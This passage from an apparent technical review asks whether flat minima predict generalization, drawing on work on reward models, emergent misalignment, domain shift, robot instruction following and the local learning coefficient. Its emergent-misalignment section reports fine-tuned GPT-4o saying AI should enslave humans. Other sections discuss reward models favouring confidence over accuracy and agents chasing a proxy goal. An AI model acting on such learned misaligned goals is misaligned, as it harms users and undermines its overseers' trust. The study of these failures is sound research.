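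Two solutions can also be in the same valley when there is a barrier on the straight line between them. Juneja and colleagues found curved paths of nearly constant MNLI loss between the clusters, along which the HANS loss rose to a peak. The four-weight reward model has the same geometry. Take its flattest accuracy-only and confidence-only solutions with positive weights. Halfway along the straight line between them, the loss is 0.125 because an accurate answer scores 0.5 instead of 1, but a curve of zero loss also joins them. In the two-weight version, the solutions compute the same two functions, but the straight line between them has zero loss. Linear connectivity therefore depends on the parametrization, as sharpness does.

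Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* that two models that are not linearly connected use different mechanisms to make their predictions. This claim has to allow for symmetries, because flipping the signs of all four weights leaves the reward model's function unchanged, yet a barrier separates the two versions. The converse also fails, since the two-weight solutions are linearly connected but use different features.

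### Reward models trained on the same preferences

Reward models show a similar pattern. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pre-trained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, then made five reward models from each. They did this for three tasks and three model sizes. The 25 models for each task and size were about equally accurate on held-out data. For judging helpfulness, the standard deviation of their accuracy was at most 0.7 percentage points.

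Each reward model then picked the best of 16 answers. Two models from different pre-training runs picked different answers more than half the time, both on helpfulness and on summaries. Models from other pre-training runs also gave the chosen answers significantly lower scores than the model that chose them did. Near ties between good answers could explain some of the different picks, but not these lower scores. Reward models from the same pre-training run agreed more, so part of what they had learned came from pre-training, before any training on preferences.

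Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that these inherited differences can concern values. They trained reward models from two language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. They scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based reward model ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher than the Gemma-based one did, and words about love and relationships lower. The gap narrowed early in training, then levelled off. Training on around 100,000 comparisons mostly removed it, but a third reward model, based on Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both after that much data.

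More preference data can therefore reduce an inherited leaning if the data tests it. In the linear example, more answers of the same kind would never change $w_p - 3w_t$. Comparing the sharpness of the Llama and Gemma models wouldn't show which has better values, since they have different architectures and parameters.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour far beyond that task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning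 was about 50%. The researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

At least two rules fit the training data, "write insecure code" and "harm the user". The two rules lead to similar answers on the coding tasks but diverge widely elsewhere. A control experiment supports this reading. It gave the flaws an innocent explanation by having the users in the training data ask for insecure code, for example for teaching, and the same code then did not produce similar misalignment.

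The broad behaviour still depends on context. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to continue number sequences with numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that switching the format of the training data between requests for advice and coding can greatly reduce misalignment even if the content stays the same.

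### A search for a better-behaved solution

If a narrow rule fits the data as well as a broad one, a different training run might produce a model that follows the narrow rule. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such a run by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with 29 different learning-rate schedules, which set how the learning rate changes during training. In some schedules the learning rate decays smoothly, with or without restarts, and in others it repeatedly rises and falls.

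The researchers tested the models on 24 questions from the original work on emergent misalignment, 320 questions about harmful behaviour, and up to 200 ordinary user questions. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and harmlessness. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better score, and recorded the largest difference in score:

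| Questions | Number | Largest gain in alignment | Largest gain in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original misalignment questions | 24 | 16.1 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary user questions | 24 | 9.9 | 18.8 |
| Ordinary user questions | 200 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Harmful behaviour | 24 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| Harmful behaviour | 320 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The gains look substantial with 24 questions but nearly vanish with more, so they were probably mostly noise. No schedule gave a clearly better-behaved model at a similar or lower training loss. On the 320 questions about harmful behaviour, the correlation between training loss and alignment was 0.84, so models that fitted the bad financial advice more closely were generally more misaligned. Comparing the sharpness of such models would therefore require matching them on training loss, as Jiang and colleagues tried to do with image classifiers.

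The experiment can't show that every good fit to this data is broadly misaligned. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found meaningfully different minima. All the runs started from the same model, and the loss curves for different schedules often ended up close together. The researchers also used only LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They left measuring sharpness to future work, so the results don't show whether the schedules led to flatter or sharper solutions.

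### Shared directions in misaligned models

*Shared parameter subspaces and cross-task linearity in emergently misaligned behavior* (Arturi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that became misaligned through fine-tuning on different harmful datasets had weight changes in similar directions. Models on the straight line between the weights of two misaligned models were broadly misaligned too. This resembles the BERT clusters, in which models with the same shortcut were linearly connected. The result suggests that broad misalignment occupies a connected region of parameter space, but not that this region is flatter than one where a model learns only the narrow task. However, models that start from the same weights and move only a short distance may be linearly connected whatever they have learned.

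Research on activations, the signals inside the network as it processes text, has produced mixed results. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that insecure code and toxic text involve closely related activation directions. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* describes a case where the directions were not interchangeable. Removing a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice more misaligned, while removing the medical model's own direction made it less misaligned.

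Differences in measurement may account for some of the disagreement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets and finds that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways. Chance was the main source of variation among the copies of BERT, but this study did not repeat its 104 combinations of model and dataset with different random seeds, so we can't tell from its results how much of the variation is due to chance.

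*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) tested whether changes in the weights could signal when a model was becoming misaligned. It tracked gradient size and the similarity between weight updates during repeated rounds of harmful and corrective fine-tuning. Both measures sometimes shifted, but not reliably when behaviour changed.

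## Flatness when the data distribution changes

Models that fit their training data equally well can follow different rules in new situations, as the copies of BERT did. A measure that revealed the difference in advance would be useful because developers can't test a model on situations nobody has foreseen. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts evaluation methods by how much test data they need, and flatness is one of the few properties it lists for when there is no test data. But flatness predicts generalization inconsistently even when new data resembles the training data, and *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) adds that in modular arithmetic, flatness alone cannot cause generalization.

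The type of distribution shift matters. In a *diversity shift*, new kinds of input appear but the correct answer to any given input stays the same, as when an image classifier trained on photographs has to label sketches. In a *correlation shift*, the link between inputs and correct answers changes. In ColoredMNIST, a standard example made up of coloured handwritten digits, the link between colour and label reverses at test time. A similar shift would occur for a reward model if confident answers were usually accurate in its training comparisons but usually wrong later.

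### The SWAD bound

The best-known theoretical case for flatness under distribution shift comes from Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*. They consider a model trained on $I$ source domains $D_i$, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and tested on a new domain $T$, such as sketches. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every setting of the parameters satisfies

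$$L_T(w) \;<\; \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\gamma}\hat L_D(w+\epsilon) \;+\; \frac{1}{2I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathrm{Div}(D_i,T) \;+\; \max_k\sqrt{\frac{v_k\ln(m/v_k)+\ln(N/\delta)}{m}}$$

The first term is the robust training loss, the highest training loss within a distance $\gamma$ of the solution. It equals the ordinary training loss plus worst-case sharpness.

The second term measures how far the new domain is from the training domains. $\mathrm{Div}$ is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that two domains give to the same set of inputs. It is 0 for identical domains and 2 for domains that do not overlap.

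The third term accounts for the limited amount of data. $m$ is the number of training examples, and $N$ is the number of small regions, with a size set by $\gamma$, needed to cover the parameter space. The VC dimension $v_k$ measures how flexibly the models in region $k$ can fit arbitrary labels.

Flatness affects only the first term. If two models have the same training loss, but one has a worst-case sharpness of 0.10 and the other 0.01, the flatter model's bound is lower by 0.09. This difference is the same whether the new domain is identical to the old ones or has nothing in common with them. The divergence term doesn't contain the model's parameters, so the bound ranks any two models in the same order for every target. A reward model that learned to reward accuracy gets a better bound than one that learned to reward confidence only if it is also flatter on the training data.

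*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) similarly argues that flatness does not affect the distribution shift, so the bound does not control the error on the new domain.

The terms are also large in practice. Photographs and sketches hardly overlap as collections of pixels, so the divergence term is close to 1, the largest possible loss. Cha and colleagues used a network with about 23 million parameters. If the parameter space is ten times as wide as $\gamma$, then $\ln N$ is about 53 million, and with 10,000 training images the third term is about 73. Cha and colleagues point out that this term grows without limit as $\gamma$ shrinks, although it should approach the value for ordinary training.

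They also assume that a single function gives the correct label in every domain, which rules out correlation shift. Without this assumption, the bound would need another term for the difference in labels, and flatness wouldn't reduce that term either.

### Flatness and small changes to the inputs

A later bound tries to connect flatness to the shift itself. Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, divide all possible examples into $K$ cells. A model is robust if its loss on any example differs by at most $\varepsilon$ from its loss on a training example in the same cell. With $n$ training examples and a maximum loss of $M$, they show that

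$$L_T \;\le\; \hat L_S + M\,d_K(S,T) + 2\varepsilon + 3M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2+2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

The shift term $d_K$ sums, across all cells, the difference between the share of training examples and the share of new examples in each cell. If every digit in a test set is tilted slightly but stays in its original cell, $d_K$ is zero, even if no test image matches a training image exactly. The only remaining term is then the model's sensitivity, $2\varepsilon$.

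Zou and colleagues prove an upper bound on $\varepsilon$ that is smaller for flatter solutions. They measure sharpness as the squared norm of the weights multiplied by the trace of the Hessian. The proof builds on Petzka and colleagues' link between distorted features and changed weights. It covers networks with one hidden layer, with random incoming weights and trained outgoing weights. It also requires that the worst-fitted training example in each cell lie close to a point where the loss is lowest.

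Under the theorem, flatness therefore helps with a diversity shift only if the shift is local, and not when the shift brings new kinds of example. If a tenth of the new examples fall in cells that contain no training data, the shift term is at least $0.2M$, however flat the model is. Larger cells would leave fewer of them empty, but the loss would vary more within each one. Smaller cells need more data, with about 50 training examples per cell required to bring the last term down to half the maximum loss. In one of Zou and colleagues' synthetic tests, with 500 examples and 1,000 cells, that term is about five times the maximum loss, so the bound guaranteed nothing, even though it was tighter than the older one they compared it with.

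The experiments partly support the theory. Small networks were trained on handwritten digits rotated by some angles and tested on digits rotated by another. Flatter networks were generally more accurate on the new angle. Rotation suits the theory well because a slightly rotated digit looks much like the original and keeps its label.

A second experiment, on linear regression, changes the correct answers instead. Zou and colleagues generated labels from a true weight vector and then rotated that vector by an angle $\alpha$. Models trained with a stronger penalty on large weights were flatter and had lower losses under large shifts. But there is a less encouraging explanation for this result. Suppose the true vector has length 1, the inputs are independent with variance 1, and training finds $c$ times the true vector. The mean squared error after the rotation is

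$$1 + c^2 - 2c\cos\alpha$$

A model with $c=1$ has an error of 0 before the shift and 4 once the true vector has completely reversed. With $c=0.5$, the error rises from 0.25 to 2.25, and with $c=0$ it stays at 1. The $c=0$ model is the flattest by Zou and colleagues' measure and the least affected by the shift, but only because it gives the same output for every input.

### Does averaging help because it is flat?

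Cha and colleagues' training method, also called SWAD, averages a network's weights from every step in a stretch of training. The stretch starts when the loss on held-out data first stops improving and ends when that loss has clearly begun to rise. Such averages tend to lie near the middle of a flat region, while ordinary training often stops near its edge.

Cha and colleagues tested the method on five image collections, each with several domains. They trained on all but one domain, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each domain. Accuracy averaged 66.9% over the five collections, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training and 64.5% for the best single earlier method. Part of the gain over ordinary training came from longer training. On the largest collection, they trained for three times as long as the standard protocol, and the extra time also improved ordinary training by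 3.1 points. Their own reruns of ordinary training averaged 64.2%, and the method's gain over those was 2.7 points.

This was a strong result in 2021, and it did much to popularize flatness as a remedy for distribution shift. But averaging changes more than flatness, and the comparison with SAM suggests that flatness isn't the whole explanation:

| Accuracy on new domains | PACS (photos, art, cartoons, sketches) | TerraIncognita (wildlife photos from different locations) | Average of five collections |
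|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 46.1% | 63.3% |
| SAM | 85.8% | 43.3% | 64.5% |
| SWAD | 88.1% | 50.0% | 66.9% |
| SAM and SWAD together | 87.1% | 45.3% | 65.5% |

SAM targets flatness directly, and on PACS it found flatter solutions on average than ordinary training, but it helped much less than SWAD. Adding SAM to SWAD also made the results worse. If SWAD's solutions were flatter still, that could explain the first result but not the second. Cha and colleagues suspected that SAM makes the weights along a training run more alike, which leaves less to gain from averaging them.

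Ramé and colleagues turned this suspicion into a theory. When the weights of several models are close together, averaging them has nearly the same effect as averaging the models' predictions. For $M$ models trained in the same general way, the expected squared error on new data is then approximately

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance}$$

Bias is the error that remains in the average prediction over all possible training runs. Variance measures how much individual runs differ from that average, and covariance measures how far they err in the same direction. The formula leaves out a further term, which grows as the models' weights move apart. If the variance is 0.10 and the covariance is 0.02, averaging 20 models reduces their combined contribution from 0.10 to 0.024 and leaves the bias unchanged.

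In the reward model with weights for confidence and accuracy, this can happen without any change in flatness. Two training runs might end at (0.4, −0.2) and (0.2, 0.4), where the first number is the weight on confidence. Both fit the training data perfectly and have the same Hessian. An accurate but hesitant answer should score 1, but the two models give it −0.2 and 0.4, for an average squared error of 0.90. The averaged model has weights of (0.3, 0.1), the same Hessian, and a squared error of 0.81. Averaging removes the differences between the runs, but the new model still gets most of its score from confidence because both runs did.

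Ramé and colleagues show, under simplifying assumptions, that variance grows as the new inputs move away from the training inputs, so averaging should help with diversity shift. This fits the five image collections, which mostly change the style, source or location of the pictures. Correlation shift and kinds of input that training never covered both add to the bias, which averaging does not reduce. As the theory predicts, averaging failed on ColoredMNIST. Their own method averages models from separate training runs, which differ more than the stages of one run do, and it set new records on the same benchmark.

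### Flatter models that did worse

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough test of the link. Earlier studies mostly used small image classifiers and plain sharpness, while this one focused on transformers and on adaptive sharpness, which rescaling doesn't affect.

The researchers also controlled for confidence in half of their measurements by dividing each set of logits by its standard deviation before computing the loss. With this change, multiplying the output layer by a constant no longer affected the sharpness. They measured both worst-case and average sharpness, using several perturbation sizes. Comparing only models with the same architecture and training set, they checked whether sharpness correlated strongly with error or, failing that, whether the very flattest models all did well.

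They studied three groups of image classifiers:

- 56 transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with different amounts of regularization and data augmentation.
- Similar transformers pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the standard one.
- 72 versions of CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and their captions. One was the original, and the others had been fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings.

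They tested each model on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on several shifted sets, including ImageNet-R (artistic renditions of the same objects) and ImageNet-A (natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong). The table gives rank correlations between sharpness and error, at the middle of the three perturbation sizes they tried for each measure. A positive number means flatter models tended to make fewer errors.

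| Models | Adaptive sharpness | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | Worst-case | −0.42 | −0.27 | −0.41 |
| Trained from scratch | Worst-case, normalized | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.07 |
| Trained from scratch | Average, normalized | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Pre-trained on more images | Worst-case | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Pre-trained on more images | Worst-case, normalized | −0.48 | −0.46 | −0.51 |
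| Pre-trained on more images | Average, normalized | −0.12 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | Worst-case | 0.20 | −0.51 | −0.58 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | Worst-case, normalized | 0.04 | −0.39 | −0.41 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | Average, normalized | −0.21 | −0.02 | −0.06 |

Flatness did predict better performance for models trained from scratch, an exception to the paper's pessimistic summary. In this group, normalized average sharpness ranked about 72% of pairs correctly on ImageNet and did nearly as well on the artistic renditions. But the same measure was slightly misleading for models that had seen more images in pre-training, so validating it on the first group would not have justified trusting it on the second.

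The CLIP models show that a sharpness measure's success on familiar data doesn't guarantee its success on different data. Worst-case sharpness had a weak positive correlation with error on ImageNet. On the hard photographs the correlation was −0.58, so the sharper of two models had lower error in about 79% of pairs.

Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this reversal to the learning rate. Higher learning rates in fine-tuning gave flatter solutions, but they also did more damage to the features that CLIP had learned from a much larger body of data. Those features make CLIP robust to unusual images. A model trained from scratch has no such features to damage, and a high learning rate can improve generalization. Sharpness therefore varied with the learning rate in both cases, but the learning rate affected performance differently.

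The study also included 50 of McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT. Their error rates on examples that test the word-overlap shortcut ranged from 45% to 95%, which is enough variation for a useful measure to detect. The correlation between error rate and worst-case sharpness was between −0.09 and −0.24, depending on the version of the measure. With one measure of average sharpness it reached −0.58, so sharper models again tended to make fewer errors. On examples that test a different shortcut, flatter models did slightly better by the average measures.

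One possible objection is that many of these models hadn't reached a minimum, where curvature is easiest to interpret. To check this, the researchers trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Flatter convolutional networks tended to do better than sharper ones trained with the same data augmentation, but this didn't hold across networks with different augmentation. Among the transformers, sharper models tended to do better on ordinary test images for all 48 combinations of measure and perturbation size, and on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images for 47 of the 48.

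These are correlations among models that differ in how they were trained, so they don't show that flattening a particular model would make it worse. But they are strong evidence against using sharpness to choose between finished models. A developer who picked the flattest fine-tuned CLIP model would probably have chosen one of the less robust ones.

### The right measure depends on the data

Andriushchenko and colleagues also studied a model simple enough to show what adaptive sharpness responds to. It makes a linear prediction, but each weight is a product of two parameters, $\beta_i = u_i v_i$. If the input features are uncorrelated and equally scaled, a suitable choice of the range for each parameter gives

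$$S_{\text{avg}} = \sum_i |\beta_i|, \qquad S_{\max} = \max_i |\beta_i|$$

up to a constant that depends on the size of the perturbation. Strictly, uncorrelated features would leave only one linear rule that fits the data, so the formulas are only a guide to cases where many rules fit.

Suppose one solution has weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and another has a weight of 0.4 on each of the four features. The first has an average sharpness of 1 and a worst-case sharpness of 1. The second has an average sharpness of 1.6 and a worst-case sharpness of 0.4. The one-feature solution is therefore flatter by average sharpness, and the four-feature solution is flatter by worst-case sharpness. Average sharpness is the better guide if the correct rule depends on few features, and worst-case sharpness is the better guide if the rule depends on many features about equally.

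The researchers trained 200 such models on a task with 200 features, of which only a tenth mattered. Average adaptive sharpness correlated with test loss at about 0.8, while worst-case sharpness could show the opposite trend. Choosing the right measure therefore required knowing something about the correct rule. To choose one for a model's values, developers would need to know whether the intended value shows up in a few features of an answer or in many, which they rarely know.

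### Agreement between domains

Training data often comes from several sources, and differences between them contain information that the curvature of the combined loss leaves out. Ballas and Diou (2026), in *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary*, consider training domains drawn at random from a larger population of domains. They add a little random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the trained weights. On average over the population, the loss then exceeds the best achievable loss by approximately

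$$\frac{1}{2K}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\bar H^{-1}\Sigma_g\big) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(\bar H)$$

Here $K$ is the number of training domains, $\bar H$ is the average Hessian, and $\Sigma_g$ measures how much the domains' gradients differ at the best solution. The first term contains the inverse of the curvature, so differences between the gradients increase it more when the loss is flatter.

Suppose there is one parameter, four training domains and a gradient variance of 1. With weight noise of 0.1, the excess loss is 0.13 if the curvature is 1 and 0.50 if the curvature is 100, so the flat case is better. With noise of 0.01, the excess loss is 0.125 if the curvature is 1 and 0.006 if it is 100, so the steep case is better. This is the tilted valley from the discussion of large-batch training, with a different tilt for each domain. Flatness helps in this formula only because of the noise.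 Ballas and Diou suggest that optimization might produce such noise, but a developer usually deploys one fixed set of weights.

They also prove that neither term limits the other, so a loss can be arbitrarily flat while its domains disagree by any amount.

Checking for agreement between domains can sometimes expose a shortcut that flatness misses. Suppose one domain of the reward model's training data contains confident but wrong answers. At the confidence-only solution, this domain's gradient pushes the weight on confidence down, and once the weight has fallen, the other domains' gradients push it back up. But if confidence accompanies accuracy in every domain, all the gradients are zero at the confidence-only solution, so the check does not reveal the shortcut.

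Ballas and Diou's training method, SAGE, combines a modified version of SAM's uphill step with random noise that grows when the domains' gradients disagree. On the same five image collections that Cha and colleagues used, but starting from a larger model pre-trained with CLIP, SAGE reached 78.9% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for ordinary training and 76.2% for SAM. Gradient agreement seems to contribute little, at least on the one collection where they removed the parts of the method in turn. Accuracy there was 87.1% with the full method and 86.8% without the noise. They acknowledge that the theory motivates the method but doesn't prove that either part reduces the term it targets.

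### Robots that ignore new instructions

A robot study gives the most encouraging recent evidence that flatness helps under distribution shift. Some robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers start with a model that already connects images and text, then fine-tune it on a small number of demonstrations. This can cause *instruction blindness*. A robot trained to pick up the cream cheese in one scene may pick it up again when someone asks for the butter, even though butter appeared often in the model's pre-training data.

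Zhang and Bisk (2026), in *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models*, fine-tuned one such model, $\pi_{0.5}$, on 40 simulated tasks. They then tested it on familiar scenes with instructions that had not been paired with those scenes in training. The table compares four versions trained with the same reduced learning rate. It gives worst-case sharpness as a percentage of one plus the loss.

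| Fine-tuning method | Sharpness | Success on LIBERO-PRO | Success on LangGap | Success on LIBERO-CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced learning rate only | 0.022 | 35.6% | 33.2% | 48.5% |
| With weight averaging | 0.015 | 34.6% | 35.1% | 46.4% |
| With SAM | 0.010 | 42.2% | 35.5% | 51.4% |
| With SAM and weight averaging | 0.012 | 43.6% | 38.2% | 53.3% |

SAM improved the average on all three benchmarks without any extra data, and success on the original training tasks stayed within about one percentage point of the standard model's 96.9%. Zhang and Bisk also tested it on five pick-and-place tasks with a real robot arm, where the success rate with new instructions rose from 13.8% to 36.3%.

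Flatness doesn't explain all of these results. Weight averaging made the model flatter than the reduced learning rate alone did, but lowered success on two of the three benchmarks. Combining SAM with averaging produced a slightly sharper model than SAM alone did, but that model did better on all three.

SAM also accounts for only part of the paper's headline gains. On LIBERO-PRO, the model with SAM beat the standard fine-tuned model by 16 percentage points, but more than 9 of those points came from the reduced learning rate. The reduced learning rate may have helped for reasons other than flatness. In a separate analysis, Zhang and Bisk measured the standard model's sharpness at 0.016, which would make it flatter than the model with the reduced learning rate if the two measurements are comparable.

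This fits the CLIP results better than it first appears to, because in both cases gentler fine-tuning preserved abilities learned in pre-training. The flattest CLIP models tended to be those that high learning rates had moved furthest from their original features, so flatness was a sign of damage. Zhang and Bisk kept the learning rate fixed and used SAM to flatten the solution, which seems to have reduced the damage.

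The robot's new situations were also favourable, because the pre-trained model already had a useful ability for fine-tuning to preserve. The scenes and instructions were familiar and only their combinations were new, and Zhang and Bisk assume that the model can already tell the instructions apart. A reward model whose training never required it to distinguish accuracy from confidence has no such ability, and flat fine-tuning on the same data would not supply it.

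## The local learning coefficient and goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues saw the same failure as in CoinRun in an agent trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. One explanation is that training favours simple goals, and "go to the corner" is simpler than "go to the cheese". This explanation, if correct, would undermine the last premise of the argument from flatness.

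Testing this explanation requires a measure of simplicity. The most developed candidate is the *local learning coefficient* (LLC), which comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models like neural networks. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapts the coefficient to individual trained networks and gives a practical way to estimate it.

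### Volume instead of curvature

The LLC starts from the same idea as the description-length argument for flat minima, that a solution is simple if one can specify it without much precision. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. If the loss curves upwards in all $d$ directions, then for small $\epsilon$

$$V(\epsilon) \;\propto\; \frac{\epsilon^{d/2}}{\sqrt{\det H}}$$

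where $\det H$ is the product of the curvatures. Neural networks usually have some directions with no curvature, such as the rescaling direction in the two-weight network. A single zero makes the whole product zero, and the formula breaks down. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, note that the Hessian doesn't contain enough information to determine how the volume shrinks at these *degenerate* minima.

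The one-weight losses $w^2$ and $w^4$ both have their minimum at zero, but only $w^4$ has zero curvature there. To keep the loss below $\epsilon$, the weight must stay within $\epsilon^{1/2}$ of zero for $w^2$ and within $\epsilon^{1/4}$ for $w^4$. Making $\epsilon$ 10,000 times smaller narrows the range by a factor of 100 for $w^2$ but only 10 for $w^4$. The Hessian at zero is the same for $w^4$, $w^6$ and a loss that ignores the weight altogether.

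Watanabe's general formula is

$$V(\epsilon) \;\approx\; c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, and $m$ is a whole number that equals 1 in simple cases. The LLC is ½ for $w^2$ and ¼ for $w^4$. It is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the solution each time the tolerance halves, so a lower value means a simpler solution. It is at most $d/2$ and often much less. *Math for AI safety* (2026) stresses that "simpler" in this theory means a smaller coefficient, not fewer parameters.

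Lau and colleagues proved that smooth, reversible changes of parameters leave the LLC unchanged, so rescaling a network can't alter it. This is possible because the LLC doesn't depend on how large the curvatures are. Valleys with curvatures of 1 and 100 both have an LLC of ½, since curvature affects only the constant $c$. A low LLC therefore doesn't imply low sharpness.

In the four-weight version of the reward model that weighs accuracy and confidence, the flattest solution depended on the units used to measure confidence. The LLC doesn't have this problem, but only because it is ½ for every solution that fits the data, since the loss rises in exactly one direction around each. The LLC therefore can't distinguish a model that rewards accuracy from one that rewards confidence.

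### When a simpler, worse solution wins

A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one set of weights. It keeps a probability distribution over all of them, called the posterior, and after $n$ examples the probability of weights $w$ is proportional to $e^{-nL_n(w)}$ times their probability before any data. Here $L_n$ is the average loss on the examples. A region of parameter space can have a high total probability because its weights fit well or because many of them fit fairly well. Weights whose loss is more than about $1/n$ above the region's minimum contribute little, so the volume that counts is $V(1/n)$, which is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. The region's total probability is then roughly proportional to $e^{-nL_n}n^{-\lambda}$. The negative logarithm of this is the *free energy*:

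$$F_n \;\approx\; n L_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n$$

The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. The first term of the free energy scales with $n$ and penalizes poor fit, while the second scales with $\log n$ and penalizes complexity. Since $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, the learner eventually favours the better fit, but it can favour a simpler, less accurate solution while data is limited.

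Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the formula to reinforcement learning. They replaced the loss with *regret*, $G$, which is how far a policy's average reward falls short of the best possible. The number of examples becomes the number of episodes. Suppose policy 1 is simpler than policy 2 but has higher regret. Their free energies are equal when $nG_1+\lambda_1\log n = nG_2+\lambda_2\log n$, which gives a critical sample size $n^*$:

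$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}{G_1-G_2}$$

Below $n^*$, the learner prefers the simpler, worse policy. In Elliott and colleagues' experiment, the average LLC estimates for two policies differed by 202.5. With an illustrative regret gap of 0.05, the right-hand side is 4,050 and $n^*$ is about 43,000 episodes. With a gap of 0.01, $n^*$ is about 252,000.

If the two policies have the same regret, there is no critical sample size, and the odds in favour of the simpler one keep growing in proportion to $n^{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}$. With an LLC difference of 2, 10,000 episodes multiply the odds by 100 million. This is why *Patterning* (2026) describes the LLC as determining which algorithm the posterior favours among solutions with equal loss. In the original CoinRun training, the coin never moved, so more levels of the same kind would only have strengthened a Bayesian learner's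 preference for the simpler goal.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) illustrates the trade-off with a small network that compresses six features into two dimensions. One solution arranges five of the features as a pentagon, with a loss of 0.069 and an LLC of 7. Another arranges all six as a hexagon, with a loss of 0.048 and an LLC of 8.5. The hexagon's LLC is higher because three parameters that can vary without changing the loss at the pentagon cannot do so at the hexagon, and each adds ½.

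The critical sample size is approximate. Its formula omits smaller terms, and the online post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that in networks with many parameters this can cause very large errors at realistic amounts of data. Elliott and colleagues add that the learner's starting distribution can delay or prevent a switch. They proved the formula for optimal policies, but for a policy that is only locally optimal, such as one that seeks the wrong goal, it depends on a further condition that must be checked in each case.

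In reinforcement learning, $n^*$ also depends on the units of reward, which are arbitrary. Doubling every reward doubles the regret gap and lowers $n^*$, but it changes neither the LLCs nor which policy is best. For example, when the gap rises from 0.05 to 0.10, $n^*$ falls from 43,000 to about 20,000.

### Estimating the LLC

For most networks nobody can compute the LLC exactly. Lau and colleagues estimate it by letting the weights wander around the trained solution $w^*$. Each step moves them slightly downhill on a batch of data, pulls them back towards $w^*$, and adds random noise. The estimate is the average rise in loss along the way, multiplied by a constant:

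$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big)$$

The factor $\beta$ weakens the downhill steps and is usually $1/\log n$. The formula resembles average sharpness, but the landscape determines how far the weights spread. Without the pull towards $w^*$, the weights' variance in a direction with curvature $h$ is $1/(n\beta h)$. The average rise in loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}h$ times this variance, or $1/(2n\beta)$, so the estimate is ½ for any $h$.

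The pull changes this. If it has strength $k$, the direction contributes

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+k}$$

Elliott and colleagues used $n\beta=1{,}000$ and $k=200$. With these settings, a curvature of 100 adds 0.499 to the estimate, a curvature of 1 adds 0.417, and a curvature of 0.01 adds 0.024. The estimate is therefore close to a count of the directions with a curvature well above 0.2. Rescaling or extra confidence can affect it by changing the curvatures, even though the exact LLC does not depend on their size.

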